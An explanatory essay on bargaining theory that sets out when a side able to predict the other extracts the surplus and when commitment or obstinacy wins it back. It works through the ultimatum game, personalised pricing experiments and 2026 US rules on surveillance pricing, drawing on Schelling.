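# Who gains in bargaining when one side can predict the other

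## What do two sides bargain over, and what can one predict about the other?

In bargaining, parties who would all gain from an agreement try to settle its terms. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house whose owner would sell for £50,000 or more and a buyer who would pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but they disagree about which price to set because each extra pound passes from the buyer to the owner. Wage negotiations, coalition talks, mergers and arguments over household chores also combine a shared interest in agreement with a conflict over its terms.

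Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what other people choose, contains two opposed results about bargains in which one side, the predictor, can forecast the choices of the other, the predicted party. The extraction result favours the predictor, who finds the worst terms the predicted party would accept, offers exactly those, and keeps the rest of the gain. The commitment result favours the predicted party. If the predictor knows that she will not move whatever he does, he must accommodate her or go without a deal. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic statement of this second result in the 1950s, when he argued that ignorance and obstinacy can be strengths in a bargain.

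### Dividing $100

In the ultimatum game, two people have $100 to divide. The proposer offers the responder a whole number of dollars, from 0 to 100. The responder sees the offer and accepts or refuses it. If she accepts, she gets that amount and the proposer keeps the rest. If she refuses, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round. Osborne (2004) uses the game as the simplest possible model of bargaining in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a chapter of a standard textbook.

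The surplus is the total gain from a deal compared with no deal, and the two sides bargain over how to divide it. Here it is $100, since a refusal leaves both players with nothing. If the responder could collect $30 elsewhere by refusing, the surplus would fall to $70, because she would give up that $30 by accepting a deal.

A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. It depends on what walking away brings. Negotiation teachers call this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, points out that everyone has one, however bad, since some course of action always follows a "no". A responder who cares only about money, and who leaves with nothing if she refuses, has a reservation value of $1. With $30 waiting elsewhere it is $31. (An offer of $0 in the first case, or $30 in the second, leaves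 her indifferent; assume that she then refuses.)

The textbook prediction comes from reasoning backward from the end of the game. The responder accepts an offer of $1 because one dollar is better than none. The proposer foresees this and offers $1, which leaves him $99. A higher offer would leave him less, and an offer of $0 would be refused, assuming the responder refuses when indifferent. A responder who would accept $0 gets $0. Osborne shows that if the players can split money into amounts as small as they like, $0 is the only predicted offer, because a proposer facing someone who accepts any positive offer but refuses $0 can always do better by halving his offer.

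People do not play this way. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first test, in which 42 economics students in Cologne played for sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Osborne, proposers demanded on average 65% of the sum, and 69% when they played again a week later. Responders refused almost a fifth of the offers, including one of 3 marks out of 7. The pattern has held up, and *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) reports that the usual offer is 40 to 50% of the sum. Responders nearly always accept such offers, but their willingness to accept falls towards zero for offers below 20%.

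A responder has a threshold, the smallest offer she will accept, and it can be well above $1. "Accept $23 or more, refuse anything less" is an example of a policy, a rule that says in advance how a party will respond to each thing the other might do. Game theorists call such rules strategies. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) traces the idea of describing a player by a complete plan for every contingency she might observe to John von Neumann's work of 1928. A policy need not be a threshold. The 101 possible offers can be sorted into acceptable and unacceptable in 2¹⁰¹ ways, and Güth and Kocher note that a few responders refuse offers of more than half.

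A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other does. Against a responder with a threshold of $23, the proposer's best response is to offer $23, because he would get nothing if he offered $22 and would give away an extra dollar if he offered $24. Against a threshold of $60, his best response is to offer $60, since keeping $40 is better than keeping nothing. The responder can do no better than accept an offer that exactly meets her threshold. Each player is then making a best response to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The argument works for any threshold, and Güth and Kocher observe that every division of the sum can therefore be an equilibrium outcome.

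The textbook answer rules out nearly all of these by requiring the responder's policy to be best for her after every offer, including offers that the proposer never makes. The threshold of $60 fails this requirement because refusing an offer of $59 costs her $59. A policy of refusing money is useful only for its effect on the proposer, as lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego point out, and he has already made his offer by the time she has to carry it out.

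Commitment is a way around this. It means visibly and irreversibly giving up the freedom to choose differently later. Suppose that before the proposer decides, and while he watches, the responder sets a machine to accept $60 or more and refuse anything less, then leaves the building. If she could come back and reset the machine, or if he never saw it, she would not have committed herself.

She would also have become the leader, the player who fixes a choice first, which the other player sees and then responds to. The full name is Stackelberg leader, after the economist who studied two firms that set their output one after the other. Leading can be an advantage. In the simplest version that Osborne works through, for every 16 that each firm would earn if both chose at once, the leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. The leader is not always the player who speaks first. In the ultimatum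 game the proposer always speaks first, and in the ordinary version he also leads, but once the responder has set her machine, he is responding to a choice she has already made.

### What a predictor might know

Suppose now that the proposer can predict the responder. This could mean that he knows what a deal is worth to her, which offer she will accept, or the rule by which she decides. People often treat these as the same thing, which does no harm if the responder cares only about money and calculates correctly, because he can then work out the other two from any one of them. For most responders, knowing one is not enough to work out the others.

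What a deal is worth to her need not be the number of dollars she receives. Osborne sets his students a variant in which each player dislikes inequality: the payoff is the money received minus β times the gap between the two shares, where β measures the strength of the dislike. A responder offered x dollars, with x no more than 50, gets

x − β(100 − 2x)

if she accepts, and zero if she refuses, since both players then have nothing and there is no gap. She accepts when x is greater than 100β/(1 + 2β). Let β be 0.4, so that a dollar of inequality bothers her as much as losing 40 cents. The formula gives 22.2, and in whole dollars her reservation value is $23. A proposer who knew her β could work this out without ever having seen her play.

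Knowing the other side's valuation predicts their behaviour only if they act on it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would really pay up to twenty but has firmly resolved not to go above sixteen. The seller knows the buyer's valuation exactly but still does not know what the buyer will do when refused. Laboratory evidence suggests that the gap between valuation and behaviour can be large. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) estimated people's preferences, including their concern for others, from their choices in simple two-option games, then calculated the lowest offers that people with those preferences would accept in an ultimatum game. These thresholds averaged about 3% of the sum, while an earlier experiment by other researchers had reported an average of 33.35%. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the paper acknowledges that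 two-option games may make people less likely to reject and so lower the estimates. Even so, a proposer who trusted the calculation would have made offers that many responders reject.

A proposer can know a responder's threshold without knowing the reasons for it. If he had seen her refuse $22 and accept $23 many times, he could predict her next answer with some confidence, as long as the circumstances stayed the same.

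A proposer who knows the rule behind a responder's threshold can predict how the threshold would change if circumstances changed. Suppose two responders both refuse anything under $23. One dislikes inequality, as in the formula above. The other refuses out of habit. Osborne suggests that people who spend their lives in repeated dealings learn to punish low offers, because a reputation for refusing them is profitable, and carry the habit into a laboratory, where it earns them nothing. Osborne judges the experimental evidence broadly consistent with both explanations. A proposer who knew only the threshold could not tell these two responders apart. But the second might well drop her habit if she realized she would never meet this proposer again, while the first would have no reason to accept less.

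Tests on language models, the AI systems that produce text, show the same difference more starkly, because experimenters can run the same responder hundreds of times under altered payoffs. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), researchers put a fixed schedule of offers to twelve models, once in the ordinary game and once in a version where refusing also paid. Only one model set its threshold at the level implied by the payment for refusing. Another accepted every offer in both versions, so it took 10 points over a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games where it had that choice. A third showed no threshold in the ordinary game but showed one when the payoffs changed, at the level human players usually set rather than the level implied by the new payoffs. The researchers treat a threshold that stays at the human value whatever refusal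 pays as a memorised boundary. For these models, then, a deal's value in points would be a poor guide to which offers they accept, as would their threshold in another version of the game.

Which side does better depends on which of these things the predictor knows and which of them the other side can still change.

### From a rough guess to an exact forecast

A proposer predicts a responder by assigning a probability to each of her possible answers before she gives it. If p(x) is the probability that she accepts an offer of x dollars from $100, his expected take is (100 − x) × p(x). How well he can predict her affects the shape of p.

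When his prediction is roughest, the proposer knows only how people in general behave. Suppose he is dividing $100, and 95 responders in 100 would accept $40 while 50 in 100 would accept $20. Offering $40 earns him $57 on average and offering $20 earns him $40, so he does better to offer everyone $40, including the half who would have accepted $20. Güth and Kocher reach much the same conclusion from real refusal rates. They find that the most profitable offer is either an equal split or about 40%.

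Predicting what one particular person will do is much harder than predicting how people behave in general. Güth and Kocher wrote in 2013 that researchers still could not predict individual behaviour in the ultimatum game from a player's observable characteristics. In the most direct recent attempt, *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026), 591 people completed sets of decision tasks drawn from a suite of twelve that included the ultimatum game. The researchers then trained a language model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. The person's record improved the predictions slightly, and the gain depended on the model seeing the right person's record. They measured error with a score that falls as a model gives more probability to what people actually did. On the social tasks, which include the ultimatum game, the model scored 1.127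 when it worked from a different social task. Centaur, an earlier model trained on choices pooled across many experiments without following anyone from one task to the next, scored 1.171, and an off-the-shelf language model with no training on human choices scored 1.136.

When prediction is exact, p(x) is always 0 or 1. For the responder with a threshold of $23, it is 0 for every offer up to $22 and 1 from $23 upwards, so the proposer knows her answer to any offer before he makes it. Nobody can predict a human bargainer this exactly, but game theorists study the case in games where one player can learn exactly what the other will do before choosing.

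## How does predicting the other side let a bargainer take the whole gain?

How much a proposer gains from knowing a responder's threshold depends on what he would have offered without that knowledge.

Suppose half the responders have a threshold of $20 and the other half a threshold of $40, and the proposer cannot tell which kind he is facing. If he offers $20, only half accept, and he earns $40 on average. If he offers $40, they all accept and he keeps $60, so he offers everyone $40. Now suppose he learns each responder's threshold before he makes an offer. He offers $20 to those who will take it and keeps $80, offers $40 to the others and keeps $60, and earns $70 on average.

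The proposer's extra $10 comes entirely from the responders with the lower threshold, who used to get $40 and now get $20. They got more than they would have settled for because the proposer could not tell them from people who would have rejected $20. Economists call this gain an information rent, which a party keeps because the other side does not know how little it would accept. The responders with the $40 threshold never had this rent and get $40 either way.

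If a responder's threshold is also her reservation value, a deal at that threshold leaves her about as well off as walking away, and the proposer gets the whole surplus. This extraction result holds whether the threshold is $20, $40 or $60, although a higher threshold leaves him less to take.

A proposer who can predict responders' thresholds can also make deals that would otherwise fail. Suppose that 80 responders in 100 have the $20 threshold and the rest have the $40 threshold. A proposer who cannot tell them apart now does better to offer everyone $20, which earns him $64 on average, than to offer $40, which earns him $60. The 20 responders with the higher threshold refuse, and both players get nothing in those games. A proposer who can predict earns $76 on average, because he still pays the low-threshold responders $20 and also makes deals with the others at $40. Nobody loses money compared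 with the case without prediction. Without prediction, the low offer earns more than the high one when low-threshold responders make up more than three quarters of the total, because 80q is greater than 60 when their share, q, is above 0.75.

Learning a threshold that is already fixed cannot leave the proposer worse off, since he can ignore what he has learned and make the offer he would have made anyway. This argument fails if responders choose their thresholds knowing that he will read them. Prediction alone does not win him the surplus, because he also needs to be the one making the offer. If the responder made the offer instead and he could only accept or refuse, then even if he knew for certain that she would offer $1, he would still have to choose between $1 and nothing.

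A proposer can also lose the surplus if he has a rival. Suppose a second proposer has a separate $100 to divide with the same responder, who can accept only one of the two offers, and both men know she would accept $20 if she had no other offer. If the first offers $20, the second can win her with $21, the first can raise his offer to $22, and the bidding continues until one of them offers nearly the whole $100. She ends up with almost everything even though both proposers predict her perfectly, because each man's offer raises her reservation value with the other.

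Small prediction errors also reduce the predictor's gain more than one might expect. Suppose he is dividing $100 and knows only that the responder's threshold lies between $35 and $45, with every amount in that range equally likely. If he offers $40, his best guess, she refuses half the time and he earns $30 on average. If he offers $45, she is sure to accept and he keeps $55. He does better to offer more than his best guess because offering a dollar too much loses him only that dollar, while offering a dollar too little loses him the whole deal. Exact knowledge would have earned him $60 on average. The $5 difference goes to the responder, and it equals half the width of the range, so it shrinks as his predictions improve.

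### The same calculation with prices

A seller who names a price is in the proposer's position, and the most a buyer would pay is her reservation value. Personalised pricing means charging each buyer a price based on an estimate of that value. Prices are easier to study than ultimatum games because sellers serve many buyers at once and usually know roughly how demand falls as the price rises.

Suppose buyers' values for a product are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the product costs nothing to supply. At a single price p, a fraction (100 − p)/100 of buyers will buy, so the profit per head, counting everyone who sees the price, is

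p(100 − p)/100

The seller's profit is greatest at a price of 50, where half the buyers buy and the profit is 25 per head. Those who buy have values between 50 and 100, averaging 75, so they gain 25 each. Averaged over all buyers, including those who buy nothing, that is 12.5 per head. If everyone had bought, the total gain would have been 50 per head, the average value. The remaining 12.5 is lost because people who would have paid something, but less than 50, don't buy.

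If the seller learns whether each buyer's value is above or below 50, he still charges 50 to those above, since a higher price would lose him more in sales than it brought in, and they all buy. He charges 25 to those below, and half of them buy. His profit rises to 31.25 per head, and the buyers' gain rises to 15.625. Buyers with values above 50 pay what they paid before, and those with values between 25 and 50 get a product they would have gone without.

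If the seller knows which quarter of the range each buyer's value falls in, he charges 12.5, 25, 50 and 75, from the lowest quarter to the highest. The top quarter of buyers then pay 75 instead of 50, and buyers as a group do worse than under the single price.

| What the seller knows about each buyer's value | Profit per head | Buyers' gain per head | Gain lost on sales that never happen |
|---|---|---|---|
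| Only that it lies between 0 and 100 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Which half of the range it is in | 31.25 | 15.625 | 3.125 |
| Which third | 36.11 | 12.5 | 1.39 |
| Which quarter | 39.06 | 10.16 | 0.78 |
| Which tenth | 45.25 | 4.625 | 0.125 |
| The exact value | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In every band except the lowest, the seller charges the bottom of the band, for the same reason that the proposer padded his offer. The buyers in that band keep half its width on average, which is 5 each with ten bands and would be 0.5 with a hundred. If the seller knew each buyer's value exactly, the buyers would keep nothing.

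Economists call pricing by bands third-degree price discrimination and pricing by exact value first-degree, or perfect, price discrimination. Perfect price discrimination loses none of the possible gain, because every buyer who values the product at more than it costs the seller gets it. The total gain is a third higher than under the single price, and the seller gets all of it.

### Which divisions information can produce

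Cutting the range into equal bands is only one way to sort buyers. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) shows that when a single seller sets the prices, sorting can produce any division of the gain within three limits. Buyers cannot end up worse off, since they can decline to buy. The seller cannot earn less than the best single price would bring him, since he could charge everyone that price. And the two sides together cannot gain more than they would if every worthwhile sale took place. In the example above, the seller must get at least 25 per head and the total cannot exceed 50, so the buyers could get anything from 0 to 25.

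At one extreme, the seller learns something useful about his buyers but earns no more from it. For example, a seller with no costs faces ten buyers, six who would pay 100 and four who would pay 50. He earns 600 by charging 100 and 500 by charging 50, so he charges 100. The six who buy gain nothing, and the other four don't buy.

Someone now gives him a list that sorts the buyers into two groups. One group contains all four buyers who would pay 50 and four who would pay 100. The other contains the remaining two, who would also pay 100. In the mixed group, he earns 400 whether he charges 50 and makes eight sales or charges 100 and makes four. If he charges 50 there and 100 to the other two buyers, he earns 600 in all, the same as before. Every buyer now has the product, and the four high-value buyers in the mixed group have gained 50 each, so the buyers get the whole benefit of the list.

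The result does not depend on the tie. If one high-value buyer moves from the mixed group to the other, a price of 50 brings in 350 from the mixed group and a price of 100 brings in 300, so the seller prefers the lower price. He earns 650 in all and the buyers gain 150. With a list that separated the two kinds of buyer completely, he would have earned 800 and the buyers would have gained nothing.

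Low-value buyers on this list protect high-value buyers, as the $40 responders protected the $20 ones. A seller who sorted buyers himself would separate them as finely as his data allowed. Buyers would get the better divisions only if someone else did the sorting, perhaps a marketplace that decides what its sellers can see. The sorting would also have to stay coarse, because a seller who can predict each buyer exactly no longer faces mixed groups.

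The same limits show when a proposer's knowledge cannot help responders. In the game where half the thresholds are $20 and half are $40, an ignorant proposer offers $40 and everyone accepts. No deals are lost, so better information cannot add any. The gain from a deal, measured from the responders' thresholds, averages $70, and the proposer can always secure $60 by offering everyone $40. That leaves the responders at most $10 on average, which they already get. Learning more about them can only shift money towards the proposer or leave the division unchanged. Buyers in the pricing example could gain from the seller's knowledge only because the single price had excluded half of them.

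### Do refusals refute the result?

Refusals in laboratory ultimatum games are evidence against the textbook prediction of a $1 offer. They are weaker evidence against the extraction result, which is about who gets the money above the responder's threshold, however high that threshold is.

In the experiment where responders' thresholds averaged 33.35% of the sum, a proposer who could read each threshold and offer exactly that would keep about $67 of every $100 on average. The responders' willingness to refuse therefore cuts the predictor's share from $99 to about $67, but this is still more than a proposer who offers everyone $40 can keep, which is at most $60.

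The money a responder takes home overstates her gain if she dislikes inequality. A responder with a β of 0.4 has a reservation value of $23, and a proposer who knows her β offers her no more than that. The gap between the two shares is then $54, so the deal is worth 23 − 0.4 × 54, or 1.4, to her, on a scale where refusing is worth 0. She is barely better off than if she had refused.

This defense of the result can go too far. If every refusal shows that the responder's reservation value was higher than anyone thought, no experiment could count against extraction. To test it, a researcher would need to find a responder's threshold first and then see whether it stays the same once the proposer uses it. It might not, since someone who would take $23 from a stranger could easily refuse it from a proposer who she knows has looked up her minimum. Her threshold would then depend on how he arrived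 at his offer, and the number he looked up would be wrong as soon as he acted on it. He could still push her down to the least she would accept from someone who had looked, but that could be much more than $23.

Experiments in which proposers can gather information give only partial evidence on this. *Ultimatum Offers and the Role of Transparency* studies a game in which players did not know at first what they would get if the deal fell through, but could acquire information about it. They acquired more information than was worthwhile for them. Responders accepted more often when they could see whether the other side had acquired information. One might expect the opposite if people resented being studied, although acceptance rates also depend on proposers' offers.

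In Poulsen and Tan's (2007) *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, each responder chose a minimum acceptable offer while the proposer decided whether to see that minimum, for free, before making an offer. More proposers chose to look as the experiment went on. In theory, they should all have looked and then offered the minimum, as in the extraction result, but the responder should still have received the larger share, since she can set a high minimum when she expects him to look and meet it. Poulsen (2007), in *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model, where responders receive more when proposers are likelier to get correct information about thresholds and when that information costs less. The extraction result therefore applies to people whose thresholds are already settled, or who do not think of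 themselves as choosing one.

Most shoppers probably fit that description. They decide whether a price is worth paying, and few plan their refusals to influence a seller's estimates. Retail prices are therefore a better place than the laboratory to look for extraction.

### A pricing experiment with real customers

ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company, charges employers a monthly fee. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran two randomised price experiments with the company. In the first, they quoted new business customers random monthly prices, which showed how demand fell as the price rose and how this effect varied between kinds of customer. They then trained a model to predict each customer's price sensitivity from features the company could observe, and used it to calculate the best single price and the best price for each customer.

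The second experiment tested the model's prices on new customers, because a model can fit its training data and still do badly with people it wasn't trained on. This is a stronger test than in most earlier research on personalised pricing, which generally simulated prices from past purchases without charging them to anyone.

ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month. Dubé and Misra calculated that the best single price was $327 and that it would raise profit by 55%. Setting a price for each customer would raise profit by another 19%, for a total gain of 86% over the old price. The second experiment supported these estimates. Shortly after the first experiment, the company raised its price to $249.

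Most of the increase, then, came from learning about customers in general, and the 19% came from predicting individuals. The old price was less than a third of the most profitable single price, and correcting it added much more than telling customers apart did. A company with a better starting price would have gained less from that correction.

Customers as a group did worse under personalised prices than they would have done at $327, but more than 60% of them did better. In the second experiment, nearly 70% of customers assigned personalised prices were quoted less than $327. The losses fell on the customers willing to pay most, who tended to be larger companies, with 20 employees against 10 for more price-sensitive customers. Dubé and Misra add that personalised pricing could even count as an improvement for customers overall if one gives enough extra weight to those with the least to gain.

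The finding that 60% of customers gained comes from comparing personalised prices with $327, the best single price. This comparison is reasonable for measuring what prediction adds, because a company that has learned the best single price could charge it to everyone. But it doesn't show that 60% of customers were better off than before the researchers arrived. A business quoted $250 counts as a winner, though it would be paying two and a half times the old price.

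The experiment was also far from exact prediction, as Dubé and Misra acknowledge. In the example with values from 0 to 100, exact knowledge doubles the seller's profit, and even knowing which half of the range a buyer falls in raises it by 25%. ZipRecruiter's gain was smaller, at 19%, though the comparison is rough because real demand has a different shape. Buyers in the example are better off in total when the seller knows which half they fall in, but ZipRecruiter's customers lost. Bergemann and his co-authors had shown that either could happen.

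Restricting what the seller knows does not reliably help buyers. Dubé and Misra simulated several versions in which the company could use only some of the customer features it had. Every version left customers with less in total than the best single price did, and several left them worse off than when the company used all the features. Removing data changes which buyers are grouped together, and the new groups may be worse for them.

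It is unclear how far the results apply to other companies. Dubé and Misra report that earlier researchers had found little value in the things a seller can observe about a stranger. One estimated that setting prices from demographic data alone would have raised Netflix's profits by 0.8%. Studies that used people's purchase histories predicted much larger gains. The ZipRecruiter experiment suggests that observable features can be worth a lot in some markets, but it covers one company, whose customers were businesses.

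### What companies do now

There is little public evidence of how often companies set prices this way. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began a study by questioning the consultancies and other intermediaries that sell pricing tools. Under its new leadership, the agency has complained that it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from that study, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

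The best-known recent case involves Instacart, a grocery delivery company. The NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* (2026) reports that some Instacart users paid up to 23% more than others for the same product in the same shop at the same time, and that such a gap could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, found this in a test, and Instacart ended the pricing experiment afterwards, according to Mass Market Retailers' *New York moves to curb data driven pricing practices* (2026). The test did not show that Instacart had used personal data to decide who paid more. Prices set at random would also differ between customers, and Dubé and Misra started by setting prices that way.

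Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* relays the New York City Council's account of an investigation into a retailer whose price for a television rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the shopper drove into the store's car park. If that is what happened, the retailer needed to know only the shopper's location to raise the price. Someone who has already made the trip has more to lose by leaving, so she will probably pay more than someone comparing prices at home.

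The same reasoning applies to wages, with the employer as the predictor. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data. For ride-hailing and delivery companies, the questions also cover pay. James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that the agency suspects offers to drivers may depend on information such as a driver's record of accepting earlier offers. A company with that record would be in the position of a proposer who has watched a responder refuse $22 and accept $23, and could offer the next job at the lowest rate the driver has taken before. James notes that the inquiry is not a finding that any of the companies broke the law.

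### Rules on using predictions to set prices

The FTC's definition of personalised pricing is close to the one economists use. In August 2026, when it asked for comments on a draft enforcement policy, the agency described the practice as using personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual consumer is willing to spend. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the FTC has no legal authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. Under the draft, where people would reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a company should tell them clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis, and what kinds of data it used. A company that didn't would probably be engaging in an unfair or deceptive practice, according to the passage quoted in FoodNavigator's *Feds threaten prosecution over undisclosed digital surveillance pricing* (2026).

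Some of the draft's examples concern people whose alternatives are poor. Willkie's *FTC seeks public comment on its proposed policy on personalized pricing* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a diner who cannot easily leave home, a traveller going to a funeral and a rider who has no competing apps. The rider's case matches the game with two proposers: without a rival app, nothing stops the company from charging her the most she would pay. The FTC also notes that people who know about personalised prices could protect themselves by browsing privately, hiding their location with a virtual private network, or shopping elsewhere. Private browsing makes a buyer harder to predict, while shopping elsewhere gives her a better alternative to the deal. (Buyers who know that a seller is tracking them may also start to buy differently.)

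The FTC received more than 3,700 comments before the consultation closed on 25 September, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing* (2026). The policy was still a proposal when the agency sent its orders to the nine companies a month later.

On 12 November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to go beyond disclosure and ban what its bill, Introduction 891, calls surveillance pricing. This means using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services, where an algorithm sets the prices wholly or partly. The data covered include device tracking, browsing history, biometric monitoring and purchase history, as the New York City Council (2026) explained in June. Companies that break the rule would face penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. According to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026), the bill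 was still awaiting the mayor's signature in early December. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supports it. Common Dreams reports that he has 30 days to sign or veto it, and that it becomes law if he does neither. It would take effect a year after he signs.

Maryland and Connecticut passed their own laws earlier in 2026, and New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June, according to Consumer Reports' *New York legislature passes key bill to curb personalized pricing* (2026). New York's governor had not signed it by late November. On 23 July, New Jersey's governor signed a ban that ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) describes as one of the strongest in the country.

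How a ban on personalised prices affects buyers depends on how well sellers could have predicted them. In the example with values from 0 to 100, buyers get nothing from a seller who knows every value exactly, and making that seller charge a single price would give them 12.5 per head. If the seller knows only which half of the range each buyer is in, a single price would leave buyers 3.125 per head worse off and shut out everyone with a value between 25 and 50. At ZipRecruiter, a ban that led the company to charge everyone $327 would have left customers better off in total, but most of them would have paid more than their personalised price. The case for a ban gets stronger as sellers' predictions improve, because there are fewer excluded buyers left to bring in and more of the sellers' remaining gain comes from people who would have bought anyway.

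A ban also has to deal with discounts, because a seller who may not charge one customer $80 and another $60 could set a list price of $80 and send the second customer a $20 coupon. The New York City bill allows discounts but limits the data behind them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026). A company may reward customers who knowingly joined its loyalty programme. It may offer lower prices to customers who say they belong to a group, such as veterans or teachers, but not to customers it only infers are members. It may also base a discount on a customer's purchases from that company, without combining them with other personal data. Customers could ask which data a company considered in setting their price, and how it used them.

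The exemption for purchases may leave sellers with some of their most useful information. In the research that Dubé and Misra review, the potential gains from personalised pricing were larger with purchase histories than with demographic data. Those studies used detailed panels of people's purchases, and a single shop's records may reveal less. Still, a shop that sees a customer buy the same coffee every week at full price knows that she does not need a coupon to buy it, and under the bill it could send one to everybody else.

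## Why can ignorance and obstinacy win a bargain?

The coffee drinker misses out on a coupon because the shop can see what she will pay, and she does nothing to change that amount. Schelling's essay is about people who do change it. He allowed that each side might already know the other's reservation value, but that knowledge does not settle the price. At any price acceptable to both, at least one of them would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other knows it. One of them eventually concedes because he thinks the other won't.

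A bargainer gains from a commitment that makes it clear she won't accept less. Freedom to settle for less may only be "freedom to capitulate", in Schelling's phrase, and a negotiator who lacks the authority to concede can be harder to pressure.

### A bet on the price of a house

Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. If she says she won't pay more, the seller has no reason to believe her. Schelling's answer is that she should make her claim true. If she likes the house because it is near her business, she could move the business, and the house would then be worth only $16,000 to her. But then she would gain nothing by buying it at that price.

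An enforceable bet with a third person works better. She bets that she will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and she forfeits $5,000 if she pays more. Buying at $17,000 would now cost her $22,000, so she would rather walk away. At $16,000 she owes nothing on the bet and gains $4,000. Her reservation value has fallen to $16,000, and she can prove it by showing the seller the contract. According to Schelling, the seller has then lost, unless he is angry enough to keep the house out of spite.

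The stake has to be at least $4,000 to lower her reservation value to $16,000. If she pays more than $16,000, her gain is $20,000 minus the price and the stake. With a stake of $3,000, she would still come out ahead at any price below $17,000, and a seller who worked this out could hold out for almost that much.

The bet helps the buyer when the seller can predict her perfectly. He still charges the most she will pay, as in the extraction result, but the bet has lowered that amount from $20,000 to $16,000. A seller who doesn't know about the bet might hold out for $19,000, and then there is no deal.

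Schelling admitted that the bet was artificial and gave more ordinary examples. A company can send an agent with authority to pay up to $16,000 at a time when the directors cannot meet for months. A union that wants a wage of $2 and expects an offer of $1.60 can persuade its members that only incompetent negotiators would come back with much less than $2. Its leaders then cannot accept a low offer without losing their positions, and the management knows that the leaders cannot call off the strike. Schelling noted that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such tactics deliberately.

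### When the first firm offer wins

Schelling separated the logic from the practical difficulties by imagining a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart", the bargaining is over, because the seller can only take the offer or leave it, and he does better to take it. If the seller says "$19,000, cross my heart" first, the buyer has to accept. When both know each other's reservation values, whoever speaks first wins. If only some people hold the belief, they have an advantage over everyone else, because a seller who doesn't hold it and says "$19,000" is only haggling.

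Now suppose they bargain by letter, and an offer binds its writer on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. The buyer may sign an offer of $16,000 while the seller's signed offer of $19,000 is already in the post. Neither can back down, so there is no sale.

Under these rules, it helps to be out of reach. If the buyer knows that the seller is travelling and no letter can reach him, she cannot stop him from signing at $19,000 and can avoid a stalemate only by holding back herself. Schelling compared this with the legal doctrine of the last clear chance, which asks who was last able to prevent an accident. A commitment leaves the other side with the last chance to prevent a stalemate. In the game of Chicken, a driver does the same thing by speeding up, in view of the other driver, until he cannot stop.

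### Not hearing, not understanding and not believing

Being out of reach is one of several kinds of ignorance that Schelling thought useful, and they work in different ways. The traveller can understand a commitment but cannot receive one from the other side. For the same reason, a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he has no way to contact the family.

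A second kind of ignorance, a failure to understand, is mainly a defence against threats. Schelling used "threat" to mean an undertaking to do something that would hurt both sides and that the threatener would rather not do when the time came. A threatener gains only if the threat succeeds, so he has no reason to bind himself to carry one out against somebody who cannot understand it.

Disbelief and obstinacy protect people who understand a threat but think it is a bluff, or are too stubborn to care. Schelling thought that real disbelief or obstinacy might work better than a pretence, since a prospective threatener is more likely to find it convincing. But if he fails to notice it and commits himself anyway, he has to carry out the threat and both sides lose. He therefore has to learn that the other side is incredulous, or out of town, before he commits himself.

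A person can also use obstinacy to get something. In Schelling's example, a stranger on the doorstep threatens to stab himself if the householder won't hand over $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot than if he is calm but equally serious, because bloodshot eyes make the householder think he might really do it.

If the householder could predict exactly what each visitor would do, the calm man who meant it would get his $10 and a bluffer with bloodshot eyes would get nothing. Accurate prediction helps people who really are immovable and hurts those who only pretend to be. It also helps the responder who set a machine to refuse anything under $60, because a proposer who cannot see or foresee the setting offers her $40, as he would anyone, and both get nothing. Commitment therefore helps a bargainer only if the other side can predict it, or is at least informed enough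 to know that he must give in.

### What can go wrong

Schelling did not think that these tactics were safe or easy to use. His main worry was stalemate, because the other side can often use the same tactic. Suppose two people are dividing $100, and each can bind himself to take $80 or nothing without knowing whether the other has done so. If neither does, they split the money equally. If one does, the other settles for $20. If both do, they get nothing. Let q be the probability that the other person has bound himself. Binding oneself then earns, on average,

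80(1 − q)

and staying free earns

20q + 50(1 − q)

Binding oneself is better when q, the probability that the other side does so, is below 0.6, and staying free is better when it is above. If each binds himself 60% of the time, neither has a reason to change, but 36% of their deals fail and each earns $32 on average, compared with $50 if neither could commit. Schelling also saw this compensating effect, in which people become more reluctant to commit when they recognise that the other side may already have done so.

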